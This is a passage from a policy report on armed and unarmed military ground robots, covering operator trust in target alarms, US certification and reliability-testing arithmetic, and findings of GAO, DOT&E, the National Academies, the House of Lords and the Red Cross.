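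Checking each alarm helps a great deal if the operator is accurate. Suppose the operator recognises 90 percent of real targets and rejects 90 percent of false alarms. In clear air, 78 percent of the alarms the operator approves are real. In smoke, this falls to 49 percent even if the operator is as accurate as before. If smoke also reduces the operator's accuracy to 70 percent, only 20 percent of the approved alarms are real, and the operator rejects 30 percent of the real targets the robot found.

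Experience can correct an operator's trust, but only if the operator learns which alarms were false. Ten false alarms in a row would happen about 4 percent of the time in clear air and 36 percent in smoke, so such a run is a strong hint that conditions have changed. An operator who approves alarms without learning the result gets no such hint. Missed targets are even harder to learn from, because nothing appears on the screen.

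### Training, confidence displays and forced checks

Training on failures is the most promising remedy for soldiers' misplaced trust, though the evidence is indirect. Hawley recommends hard cases that teach crews when to trust the system and when to look more closely. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to Patriot training and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But courses did not become much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. As of 2017, similar errors still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

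Operators can need this training more as the machine becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with aids that were consistently accurate than with aids whose accuracy varied. An operator whose robot navigates correctly for weeks gets little practice at noticing a false position. Simulators can provide that practice by staging failures, including ones that trigger no alarm. Some exercises need to be free of failures, because soldiers who see the robot fail in every exercise may stop using it.

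A confidence display could help operators decide which alarms to check first. Suppose the software marks 30 of the 163 alarms in smoke as high confidence, and 12 of those are real. An operator who checks those 30 first finds three-quarters of the detected targets in five minutes, whereas checking all 163 alarms takes 27 minutes. This works only if the confidence scores remain reliable in smoke, but recognition software can give high scores to wrong answers when images are unfamiliar.

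Displays can also change operators' behaviour without improving their decisions, as the description of the adviser did with the cadets. Horowitz and Kahn found that such descriptions had less influence on people who distrusted AI in general. A confidence figure may therefore most influence operators who already tend to trust the machine.

Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, report that explanations can make misplaced trust more likely when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. A label such as "tracks and turret detected" sounds convincing even when the object is a decoy. The operator would learn more by checking the thermal image.

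According to the same review, the most effective designs make people think critically about the machine's output and verify it independently. A robot could require its operator to identify an object before it shows its own answer. This takes time, and an operator already supervising other robots may start clicking through the checks. Keeping the launchers in Iraq on standby was also a forced check. It failed because the command that ended the check also fired the weapon, so designers should keep the "prepare" and "fire" commands completely separate.

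Verification also helps little if everyone makes the same mistake. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a firefight in Afghanistan in 2009 in which radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an approaching enemy. Ramos, who was leading a US Army Ranger platoon, authorised the shots, and two Rangers were wounded. No robot was involved, but Ramos thinks AI might have helped by flagging contradictions between the reports, and that a person should still decide whether to fire.

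### Should dependability come first?

Some critics think armies should worry less about operators' trust and more about whether the machine deserves it. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a US policy paper, calls brittleness, opacity and vulnerability to deception "upstream design problems, not operator problems". It argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed by the time a system reaches a unit. Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) makes a related argument about military software. If developers hear from operators only during final testing, it is too late to change the basic design, and the software often has a confusing interface and weaknesses that appear only in the field.

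Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that the real risks of military AI come from how people use it and sometimes over-rely on it. Patriot offers evidence that both the people and the system can be at fault. The crews trusted the software too much, but the software also misclassified a friendly aircraft, and the control arrangement turned an order to prepare into a launch.

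There is a strong case for making target alarms more dependable before trying to increase soldiers' trust in them. In the smoke example, cutting the false-alarm rate from 15 to 2 percent would raise the share of correct alarms from 10 to 45 percent without the operator doing anything. Restoring the detection rate to 95 percent, with false alarms still at 15 percent, would raise the share only to 11 percent. A programme that only increased soldiers' trust would leave the alarms just as unreliable and make soldiers more likely to act on them.

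Operators would still need to match their trust to the reliability of a better robot, because an enemy can look for conditions in which it fails. But designers can make that judgement easier. If a robot detects smoke thicker than any in its tests, it could stop suggesting targets and show the operator why. The operator would then have to work from a poor picture, but without alarms that are false nine times in ten.

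## How are ground robots certified, and what can testing prove?

An armed US Army ground robot needs separate decisions on its safety, performance and legality. No single certificate covers whether an Army ground robot is fit for war. Trials alone can rarely show that an armed robot is highly reliable, especially against an enemy who adapts.

### The approvals an armed robot needs

One example is a tracked robot whose machine-gun turret can find and fire at enemy soldiers by itself while an operator watches. The steps in certifying it overlap in practice, and some repeat when the design changes.

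| Step | Who decides or reports | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Programme manager, programme executive officer or Army acquisition executive, depending on the remaining risk | A list of hazards, with the severity and probability of each |
| Senior review before development | Three senior Pentagon officials | The design, test plans and a preliminary legal review |
| Developmental testing | The programme's testers, with Pentagon oversight | Component tests, simulation and field trials |
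| Safety release | Commander of the Army Test and Evaluation Command | Test data and known hazards |
| Operational testing | An independent test agency | Trials with ordinary soldiers in realistic conditions |
| Legal review | The Army's lawyers, with the Pentagon's general counsel | Intended use, effects and test results |
| Senior review before fielding | Three senior Pentagon officials | Completed tests, training, doctrine and the final legal review |
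| Materiel release | The Army's release authority for that equipment | The safety and test findings, plus plans for spares and training |

An unarmed supply robot skips the weapons review and both senior reviews, but the safety steps still apply.

MIL-STD-882E, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, governs the hazard analysis. Engineers list what could go wrong, such as the turret turning while a soldier loads it, and rate the severity and probability of each accident. A hazard that could kill someone counts as catastrophic. If its probability is "occasional", the remaining risk is high and only the acquisition executive can accept it. If the probability is "remote", the risk is serious and a programme executive officer can accept it. If the probability is "improbable", which in the standard's examples means less than one chance in a million over the robot's life, the risk is medium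 and the programme manager can accept it.

The standard also ranks the remedies, from designing the hazard out to physical safety devices, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. Relying on an operator to watch a screen and press "stop" belongs mostly in the last group. A switch that cuts power to the trigger whenever the loading hatch is open ranks much higher, and jamming does not affect it.

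Software that directly controls a lethal hazard needs code analysis as well as thorough testing. Code analysis works for a few thousand readable lines, but a neural network's behaviour comes from millions of learned numbers, so reading its code reveals little about which targets it will accept.

Developmental testing checks whether the robot meets its specification, and operational testing checks whether soldiers can do their job with it. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must hold back data that the developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. They must also try to deceive the software and assess whether users notice when the system behaves unexpectedly.

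Soldiers cannot handle a robot in a trial until it has a safety release. According to *Safety Verification*, an archived page from the Army Test and Evaluation Command (ATEC) that cites 2007 rules, a test manager prepares the release and the commander signs it. ATEC also issues a safety confirmation, which supports the later decision to field the equipment. Warrior Maven, a military technology site, reported that four armed robots bound for trials in Colorado first went to ATEC for a safety release.

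A safety release doesn't establish that a robot performs its tasks well or that its operators are skilled. Shephard Media reports that training on the Army's larger ground robots has ranged from the level needed for a safety release at one event to full courses taught by certified instructors.

In the legal review, lawyers assess whether soldiers could lawfully use the weapon. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) reports that the United States has conducted such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. Lawyers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at lawful targets. For a turret that picks its own targets, the last point depends on test results, such as how often the turret mistakes a civilian for a soldier in smoke. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 (2023) also requires legal review of modifications,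 but does not specify whether retraining the software on new pictures counts as a modification.

Before a weapon is fielded, the senior reviewers must verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways and that someone will monitor changes in how and where units use it. The directive sets no minimum reliability. It requires testing to be "consistent with the potential consequences of unintended engagement", so officials decide whether 99 percent reliability is enough or the weapon needs 99.9 percent, which takes ten times as many trials to demonstrate.

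### No airworthiness certificate for the ground

Military aircraft have a more unified certification system. A military aviation authority approves a design against standing technical criteria, then controls changes, maintenance and operating limits for as long as that type of aircraft flies. Britain's Military Aviation Authority is separate from the teams that buy and operate aircraft. The government created it after a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard.

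The nearest US Army equivalent of airworthiness certification for a ground robot is materiel release, the decision that equipment is safe, suitable for its purpose and supportable with spares and training. Units can also receive equipment under a conditional or urgent release before it meets every requirement. Materiel release mostly collects the findings of the other steps. It does not rest on set requirements, comparable to the airworthiness criteria, for how a driverless vehicle should detect a ditch or respond to a lost link.

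Britain has no such certificate either. The team that buys a land system builds a safety case for it, and a defence land safety regulator oversees the process. The defence ministry's AI directive, JSP 936, adds duties for any AI aboard, alongside the existing safety rules. Britain must also review new weapons under Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified that protocol, so its reviews rest on national policy.

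Even aviation authorities do not require a full certificate for every aircraft. They apply lighter rules to small drones, which do less damage if they fall. A similar scale for ground robots would have to account for weapons as well as weight and speed.

### How many trials are enough

Suppose a robot succeeds in each trial with probability R. A trial might be one supply run, or one decision about a possible target. The probability of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. To show reliability R with confidence C, testers need enough failure-free trials to make that probability no greater than 1 − C:

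n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At 95 percent confidence, a robot less reliable than R would pass the test at most 5 percent of the time.

| Reliability to show | Failure-free trials in one condition | In six separate conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 174 |
| 95% | 59 | 354 |
| 99% | 299 | 1,794 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 17,970 |

These numbers are large for a vehicle that travels at walking pace. The Termit robot that completed 18 supply trips in a month averaged nearly five hours on each. At that rate, 299 trips would take about 1,470 hours, or two months of nonstop driving.

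By the same formula, a short record without failures proves little. The French navigation software reached its goal in all 18 runs over a real outdoor course, which supports a reliability of only 85 percent at 95 percent confidence. That figure treats the lidar and camera versions as one system. Taken separately, each version's nine successful runs support only 72 percent.

A single failure raises the requirement from 299 trials to 473. Even a robot with a true reliability of 99.5 percent, which has half the failure rate that the 99 percent standard allows, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. A programme manager who knows this may choose an easier test course.

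Testers need 299 trials in each condition because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a robot never fails in clear air, darkness, rain, snow or tall grass, but fails 6 percent of the time in smoke. Its average success rate over the six conditions is 99 percent, but an enemy with smoke grenades can force it to operate in smoke, where the rate is 94 percent.

Trials alone can't show that the rarest and worst accidents are unlikely enough. Showing that a fatal fault is "improbable" by the hazard standard would take about three million robot lifetimes without one. Civil aviation aims to keep catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems below about one per billion flight hours, which would take three billion failure-free hours to show. Aviation authorities therefore rely on analysis of the design, backup systems and controlled maintenance as well as flight tests. They can do this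 partly because engineers understand how pumps and wings fail much better than how neural networks fail.

### Why enemies and updates break the calculation

The formula assumes independent trials. Suppose testers make ten runs a day on the same track in the same weather, and results from the same day have a correlation of 0.3. The 299 runs then carry roughly as much information as

299 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 81

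independent ones. A perfect record would support a reliability of about 96 percent instead of 99.

It also assumes that the software does not change. At ten trials a day, 299 trials take a month, so if developers release an update every two weeks, each version is replaced before its trials are complete. Wood and Hamilton note that testing and review can take longer than a company needs to build the next version, and that small changes to training data can shift a large model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace.

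Repeating all the tests after every update would be impractical, but relying on all the old evidence is risky. When a weapon changes after initial operational testing, Directive 3000.09 requires tests to confirm that critical safety features still work. It requires a new senior review only if changes to the algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures take the weapon outside its earlier approval. A programme that wants frequent updates therefore has an incentive to classify each one as minor, although many minor changes can add up to a different weapon.

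The third assumption is that test conditions match those in use. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) puts the number of possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces in the billions to trillions. Even ten features with four settings each produce about a million combinations. Testers can cover every pair of settings in a few dozen well-chosen runs, which is a good way to find faults that appear only when two conditions coincide, such as darkness and snow. But one run with a given pair cannot show how often the robot would fail in those conditions.

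Testing in a wider range of weather would help predict how a robot handles natural conditions. It would help less in predicting how the robot handles an opponent, who looks for a combination of conditions that makes it fail and then repeats it. Testers can add an opposing team to the trial, but the result depends on that team's skill, equipment and time. The guidebook also notes that US adversaries conceal their tactics and mislead observers, so any test that imitates them is partly guesswork.

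### Substitutes for more trials

Simulation can run the robot's software through huge numbers of situations without breaking a vehicle or endangering anyone. A million failure-free simulated runs would suggest a failure rate below about three in a million, but only for conditions the simulator includes. If 1 percent of real trips involve something it leaves out, such as loose wire that tangles in the tracks, the real failure rate could be as high as 1 percent. Finding out how often such things happen still takes hundreds of real trials.

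The guidebook therefore recommends using simulation to complement live testing, but warns against relying on it too heavily. It also notes that some autonomy software runs properly only at normal speed, so testers cannot always simulate a year of driving in a day.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for self-driving vehicles that the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires a safety case rather than a fixed set of road tests. For the armed robot, the top claim might be that the gun will not fire after the link fails. Supporting claims would be that the robot detects a lost link within a second, that a circuit then cuts power to the trigger, and that no single fault can bypass the circuit. Evidence for each could come from tests, analysis and inspection.

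The format makes gaps easier to find. A reviewer could object that the robot would not detect jamming that blocks only the video. The engineers would then have to change the design or the claim.

But a tidy argument can make weak evidence look strong. If a conclusion depends on ten independent claims, each 95 percent likely to be true, there is only about a 60 percent chance that all ten are true. The Nimrod that burned had a safety case, but a 2009 inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found it had missed the key dangers, partly because the people who prepared it assumed the aircraft was already safe. UL 4600 was also written for civilian vehicles, so an army would need to add claims about weapons and deliberate attack.

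Run-time monitors check the robot's behaviour while it operates and intervene when it approaches a limit. A monitor might cap the speed near people, keep the gun from turning towards friendly positions or stop the vehicle at a boundary. The guidebook describes the monitor as a "wrapper" around the autonomous software. Because the monitor follows fixed rules, engineers can check it far more thoroughly than a neural network.

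This can require much less testing. Suppose the main software does something unsafe in 1 percent of trials, and the monitor misses 1 percent of unsafe actions. If the two fail independently, an unsafe action gets through once in 10,000 trials. Showing that rate by testing the whole robot would take almost 30,000 failure-free trials, while testing the two parts separately would take about 600.

The saving disappears if both parts depend on the same faulty information. If a false satellite position causes half of the unsafe actions and also makes the monitor miss them, unsafe actions get through at least once in 200 trials. Choosing a safe response is also hard, because stopping is sensible on a test range but dangerous under drone surveillance.

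Approving a robot for only a narrow set of operating conditions reduces the number of conditions to test. An army might allow supply runs on dry tracks below 10 kilometres an hour, with no smoke and no civilians nearby. Testing one condition instead of six cuts the number of trials needed to meet the 99 percent requirement from 1,794 to 299. Staying within the approved limits is difficult because rain can start halfway through a trip, an enemy can add smoke, and a commander with wounded soldiers to collect has good reason to ignore the limits. The approval is much more useful if the robot can detect that it has left the approved conditions and its crew has a plan for when that happens.

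Step-by-step licensing extends this approach over time. The guidebook calls it task-based certification and compares it with the way people earn qualifications as they train. A robot might first be licensed to follow a vehicle, then to repeat a known route by itself, and later to carry casualties. Authorities would not license it for any task that lacked enough evidence.

That order is sensible because early mistakes do less harm. However, a robot that drives well on roads may have none of the general judgment that helps a soldier drive across a muddy field. A thousand supply runs show almost nothing about whether the software controlling its turret can recognise a surrender. If an update changes the software after the second licence, the authority has to decide whether the first two licences are still valid.

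### What US testing guidance covers

US instructions and manuals on testing set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks show practitioners how to do it, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon information centre.

| Document | Date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction 5000.98, on operational and live-fire testing | December 2024 | Binding |
| Manual 5000.101, on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems | December 2024 | Binding |
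| Guidebook on developmental testing of AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | Advice |
| Guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems | September 2025 | Advice |
| Standard AI testing methods under NSPM-11 | Due October 2026 | No public version found |

Of these, the manual has the strongest requirements for a fielded robot. It requires a plan for monitoring the system in service and detecting when incoming data no longer resemble the data from testing. It also requires test organisations to support ways to disengage the system or return to an earlier version of the software.

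But the manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, though the department plans to add both when test procedures mature. So it covers a conventional target detector but not driving software trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The directive's testing requirements would still apply if the robot were armed, but they are much less detailed than the manual.

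That gap has mattered more since the presidential memorandum NSPM-11 called for rapid adoption of the most advanced AI models, many of which are generative. The White House gave the defense secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Brief searches in early December found no published methods, but officials may have met the deadline, because the order required them to submit the methods for review and allowed for classification.

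The memorandum also called for a plan that should include an AI test range, subject to funding. Neither order mentions ground vehicles. Standard methods could still help armies compare software from different suppliers, but someone would have to adapt them to mud, smoke and jammed radios.

### Field first or test first?

The argument for fielding robots quickly is that delay also kills people. Suppose soldiers make 500 supply trips a month and one trip in 50 leaves someone dead or wounded. If an imperfect robot could take over half of those trips, six months of extra testing would lead to 30 casualties that the robot could have prevented. Early use would also expose the robot to real mud and jammers, which no test range fully reproduces.

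US officials already make this argument about weapons that shoot down drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said the counter-drone task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". A later memo is meant to shorten the approvals for buying and fielding those weapons, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). ATEC is also speeding up its safety releases and has provided accelerated ones for Project FlyTrap and other experiments, according to the U.S. Army's *ATEC streamlining Safety Release process to accelerate evaluation*.

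The objection to testing in use is that it exposes people to faults that have not yet been found. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 missions has only a 26 percent chance of appearing in 299 trials. If an army then fields 100 robots that each make two trips a day, the fault will appear about every five days. The army loses some ammunition if the fault sends a robot down the wrong track, but if it fires the gun at the wrong person, the victim may be a soldier who had no say in the decision to field the robot or a civilian who did not know it was there.

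Testing in use produces evidence only if units record their failures. Ukraine's published mission count leaves out failures, so it cannot go into the formula. According to the guidebook, "fly-fix-fly", in which developers repair safety faults only after they occur, makes safety harder to achieve.

Some of the delay comes from test-safety rules and late review rather than the number of trials. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommends updating the rules because a failure in an uncrewed vehicle poses a different risk to life from one in a crewed vehicle. Wood and Hamilton propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies so that review runs alongside development instead of beginning at the end. Advisers could catch a bad design early, but they could not speed up 299 trials, and someone independent would still have to judge the result. *Speed Over Caution*, a commentary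 from Small Wars Journal (2026), says the design of NSPM-11 similarly assumes that speed and safety can proceed in parallel.

Early fielding is usually the better choice for unarmed supply robots on routes without civilians, provided that units log every failure and soldiers know the robot is unproven. A turret that selects human targets needs much more evidence before it is fielded. The directive's testing requirements apply even under its urgent-need waiver.

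Testers could start with the functions that stop the gun from firing, such as the lock that engages when the link fails. At ten minutes a trial, cutting the link 299 times and checking that the gun stays locked would take about 50 hours. They would have to repeat the test with only the video blocked, and again after any update that could affect the lock.

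## What have independent reviewers found?

Independent reviewers have found vacant posts, unfinished work and weak policies in the US system for testing and overseeing military AI. They have examined ground robots much less closely. None of the main public reviews measured how quickly soldiers can stop a fielded robot when an enemy interferes with it.

### The Pentagon's responsible-AI programme

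The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Its staff can question officials and read internal documents, but they do not run weapons trials. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines "Responsible AI", the Pentagon's programme for making its AI safe and trustworthy. A 2022 plan set out 64 tasks for the programme. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office provides guidance, while the armed services and defence agencies do much of the work.

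By February 2026 that office had filled three of its ten posts for responsible AI, and in April its records listed 29 of the 64 tasks as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a restructuring. The council that coordinates the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a blog post that quotes the audit at length, reports that Air Force officials had trouble learning from other parts of the department while building their own oversight.

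In summer 2025, GAO also surveyed ten services, agencies and commands about one AI project each. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that three of the projects involved target recognition or counter-camouflage. An armed ground robot would need similar functions.

Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the department's responsible-AI principles, and four had not identified operational risks. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's outputs after deployment. Monitoring matters for a ground robot because it will encounter mud, smoke and decoys that were missing from its software's training data, and without monitoring the first sign of a problem may be an accident.

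The survey is weak evidence about the whole department, which had counted 378 AI projects by February 2026. GAO did not pick the ten projects at random, and even in a random sample of ten, three unsure answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. Respondents also described their own projects, so they may have left out problems they did not know about.

GAO recommended giving the council a charter and addressing the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations by email. Both were still open in late October.

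GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers 13 AI purchases across four agencies. Auditors chose the four Pentagon purchases from a classified list of more than 200 activities. They found that the Pentagon did not systematically record lessons from such purchases, including which contract terms had secured data rights or adequate testing, and it agreed to start doing so. An army that buys driving software without data rights may be unable to retest it properly after an update.

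### Testing policy and the yearly assessments

For GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), auditors visited three military test organisations, including the Army's, and read documents from eight weapons programmes. They compared Pentagon policy with four practices that leading companies use:

- involving testers early
- testing in repeated rounds
- giving testers up-to-date digital models of the product
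- collecting users' opinions throughout development

Policies for urgent purchases and for software contained some of these practices, but policies for the two routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not.

A tester who starts work on a ground robot before its design is fixed can ask engineers to equip it to record every lost link, its response and the time until contact returned. If the tester arrives just before the final trial, the robot may have no equipment to record any of this.

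The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one, which was for the Navy to make formal agreements with end users about their role in testing. It had addressed none of the 13 by August 2026, according to a letter to the defense secretary published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026). GAO's comparison shows how the Pentagon could find faults earlier, but not how well any particular trial predicted performance in combat.

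GAO also reviews the most expensive weapons every year, using programme documents, questionnaires and interviews. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) covers 104 programmes and reports that major ones now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a first usable version. The Pentagon's faster route, the middle tier of acquisition, is meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programmes that entered it between 2018 and 2025 relied on immature technologies. GAO recommended that programmes on this route start with mature technologies or develop the immature ones separately, and the Pentagon agreed.

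### The end of the Robotic Combat Vehicle

GAO's 2026 assessment has entries for 12 Army programmes, none of which is a ground robot. GAO chooses programmes by cost and status, and the Army cancelled its most ambitious ground-robot project, the Robotic Combat Vehicle, in 2025.

The Army wanted light, medium and heavy robots that could scout and fight ahead of crewed vehicles. GAO reviewed the project in 2020 alongside three other combat-vehicle programmes, and pressed the Army for better cost estimates and engineering reviews. Soldiers tried armed prototypes at Fort Carson that year and at Fort Hood in 2022. In 2023 the Army settled on one common chassis and hired four companies to build prototypes. It ended the programme in 2025 as part of a wider reorganisation. Army officials objected that a robot costing about $3 million could be knocked out by a drone costing about $800.

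That objection concerned the vehicle's price, but the robots' self-driving software had also performed poorly at Fort Carson. In August 2025 the Army awarded three companies about $15.5 million in total to install off-road driving software on its existing infantry vehicles. One of them, Overland AI, grew out of a university team in DARPA's RACER programme.

This arrangement is close to what GAO recommended a year later. If the software performs poorly, the Army will not have an expensive new vehicle that depends on it. But software tuned for one vehicle may misjudge slopes and mud on another with different weight, grip and ground clearance.

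### The Pentagon's own test office

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after scandals over weapons that had failed in testing or in combat. The armed services run most operational tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes, judges whether the tests were adequate and reports directly to the defense secretary and Congress.

Although the office is legally independent, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a reorganisation on 27 May 2025 that cut it from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number had risen to 45 by January 2026. Land warfare, the area most relevant to ground robots, kept a smaller share of its posts than any other area.

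| Area | Posts, May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | Share of May 2025 posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 | 26% |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 | 43% |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 | 53% |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 | 64% |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 | 90% |

The number of programmes under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and DOT&E decided that some no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per civilian post still rose, from about two before the staff cut to nearly four in January 2026.

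GAO examined staffing records and interviewed officials, including the staff who assess individual weapons. Those staff said they had taken on more programmes, sometimes in fields they did not know well. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that they pointed to gaps in electronic-warfare expertise, which testers need to judge whether a robot's trial included realistic jamming.

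They had an interest in criticising the cuts, but the staffing figures support their criticism. GAO concluded that weapons with undocumented faults were more likely to reach troops, though it identified no case of this happening.

Cheap robots bought quickly may get no oversight from DOT&E. In February 2026 it oversaw 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the middle-tier route. Its staff worried that the services could use that route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

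DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) has 28 chapters on Army programmes, none named after a ground robot. Two cover positioning systems, for soldiers on foot and for vehicles, that are meant to work when an enemy interferes with GPS. The systems' test results could help designers choose equipment for a robot, but wouldn't show whether a robot with that equipment could return after losing contact with its operator.

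In the report's introduction, the acting director, Carroll Quade, writes that the office "has maintained its objectivity and independence" and describes how it supports Hegseth's drive for faster weapons buying. A tester can work quickly and still report a failure. But Hegseth, whose programmes DOT&E judges, has shown that he can remove most of its staff, so the office depends on the department it oversees for its ability to produce findings, even if those findings may still be independent.

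The cuts also reduced the office's standing. According to Military Times, its senior civilian deputies had been roughly equal in rank to a two-star general when they dealt with the services. The office replaced them with more junior staff who did the deputies' work on top of their own.

The public has also lost easy access to DOT&E's findings, because the Pentagon removed the annual reports from the office's public website in summer 2026. An official cited in Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) said the reason was that adversaries could use AI to build detailed profiles of US weaknesses. The concern is plausible, because many small details can reveal more together than separately. But the reports were unclassified, and copies remain in circulation. The watchdog group POGO found that the files were still on the Pentagon's site on 17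 August, though no longer linked, and reposted them.

### The National Academies

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, published *Human-AI Teaming* in 2022 at the Air Force's request. A committee of outside experts reviewed existing research but ran no trials of its own.

The committee warned that people are poor at monitoring automation that usually works. They lose track of the situation, and the more reliable the automation becomes, the less prepared they are to take over when it fails. It wanted more research on how to show operators what an AI system is doing and is likely to do next.

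In a second study for the Air Force, in 2023, the Academies found that the service had no standard, repeatable process for testing AI. They recommended putting a senior official in charge and using red teams to attack AI systems before an enemy does.

Some of this has since happened across the Pentagon, though not necessarily because of the two studies. The 2024 testing manual and DARPA's SABER programme both provide for testing AI systems by deliberately attacking them. Progress on measuring trust has been slower, as the Army's trouble with its questionnaire showed.

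Both studies concerned the Air Force. The warning about attention should also apply to ground robots, because it is based on research into how people monitor many kinds of automation. The findings about Air Force test organisations are less relevant to the Army.

### The House of Lords inquiry

A special committee of Britain's House of Lords spent most of 2023 studying AI in weapons and published *Proceed with Caution* that December. It questioned ministers, officers, academics and companies in public but did not test weapons.

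The committee concluded that the government had not lived up to its promise to be "ambitious, safe and responsible". It asked the government to adopt an operational definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control at every stage of a weapon's life.

The government replied in February 2024. It accepted that people must remain responsible for the use of weapons, but declined to adopt a definition. It argued that existing law already prohibits the behaviour that worried the committee. Later that year the Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, which provides for named responsible officers.

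JSP 936 answers some of the committee's concerns about accountability. A definition of autonomous weapons would not by itself make any robot safer, but without one Parliament cannot easily ask how many such weapons the ministry is developing, because officials can dispute which systems count.

### SIPRI and the Red Cross

SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, published a legal study by Laura Bruun and Marta Bo in 2025 on bias in military AI. Bias here means that software systematically treats some people or objects differently because of its data or design. Bruun and Bo warn that such bias can lead a weapon or its users to mistake civilians for fighters.

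If nearly every training image of a man carrying something long shows a soldier with a rifle, the software may identify a farmer with a shovel as a soldier. More testing will not reveal the error if the test images come from the same collection.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new international rules on autonomous weapons. In 2021 it called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot adequately predict and those designed to attack people. For other autonomous weapons, it wants limits on targets, area and duration, and human supervision that allows "timely intervention and deactivation". It repeated its concerns about military AI in a submission to the UN secretary-general in April 2025.

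The Red Cross proposals would prohibit a turret that selects enemy soldiers by itself, like the one in the previous section. US policy allows such a weapon after senior review. Governments have no duty to answer either organisation. The United States and Russia have both preferred existing law to a new treaty.

### How the reviews bear on the three assumptions

The Red Cross says the law should require that a person be able to intervene in time. The National Academies' work suggests that such a requirement could fail in practice, because a working stop button is little use to a supervisor who has lost track of the robot. The House of Lords committee wanted human control throughout a weapon's life, so that people do not rely entirely on intervening in the last few seconds. These approaches are compatible, but only control exercised in advance still works when jamming cuts the link to the robot.

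**Operator trust.** The Academies wanted operators to trust a system as much as it deserves. The Pentagon's 2022 plan, according to GAO, describes trust partly as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed adoption. Those aims conflict when a system is unreliable. A soldier who hesitates to use a robot in smoke may be judging it correctly. DOT&E notes that surveys are often the only way to evaluate operators' workload, fatigue and frustration. But the West Point experiment showed that people's stated trust may not predict their behavior.

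Reviewers come closest to agreement on the assumption that test results predict behaviour in war, because several of them doubt that present testing is good enough. DOT&E calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible" and wants better simulation, checked against physical tests. GAO wants earlier and more frequent testing, and the Academies recommended deliberate attacks on the software. The Red Cross would go further and ban any weapon whose effects nobody can adequately predict.

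None of these reviewers tested any of the three assumptions on fielded ground robots. The evidence is weakest on timely intervention. Army researchers have surveyed soldiers who used an armed robot, and Ukrainian crews have described how well some models performed in trials and then in combat, but the reviews contain no comparable evidence on how long a crew under jamming takes to notice a problem, understand it and stop the robot.

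### Officials' case for speed

Pentagon leaders argue that reviewers underestimate the harm caused by delay. In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". On this view, a programme manager should accept a greater chance of buying a flawed system so that soldiers get new systems sooner. Hegseth argued similarly when he ordered cuts to DOT&E. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that he blamed redundant work in the office for slowing the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

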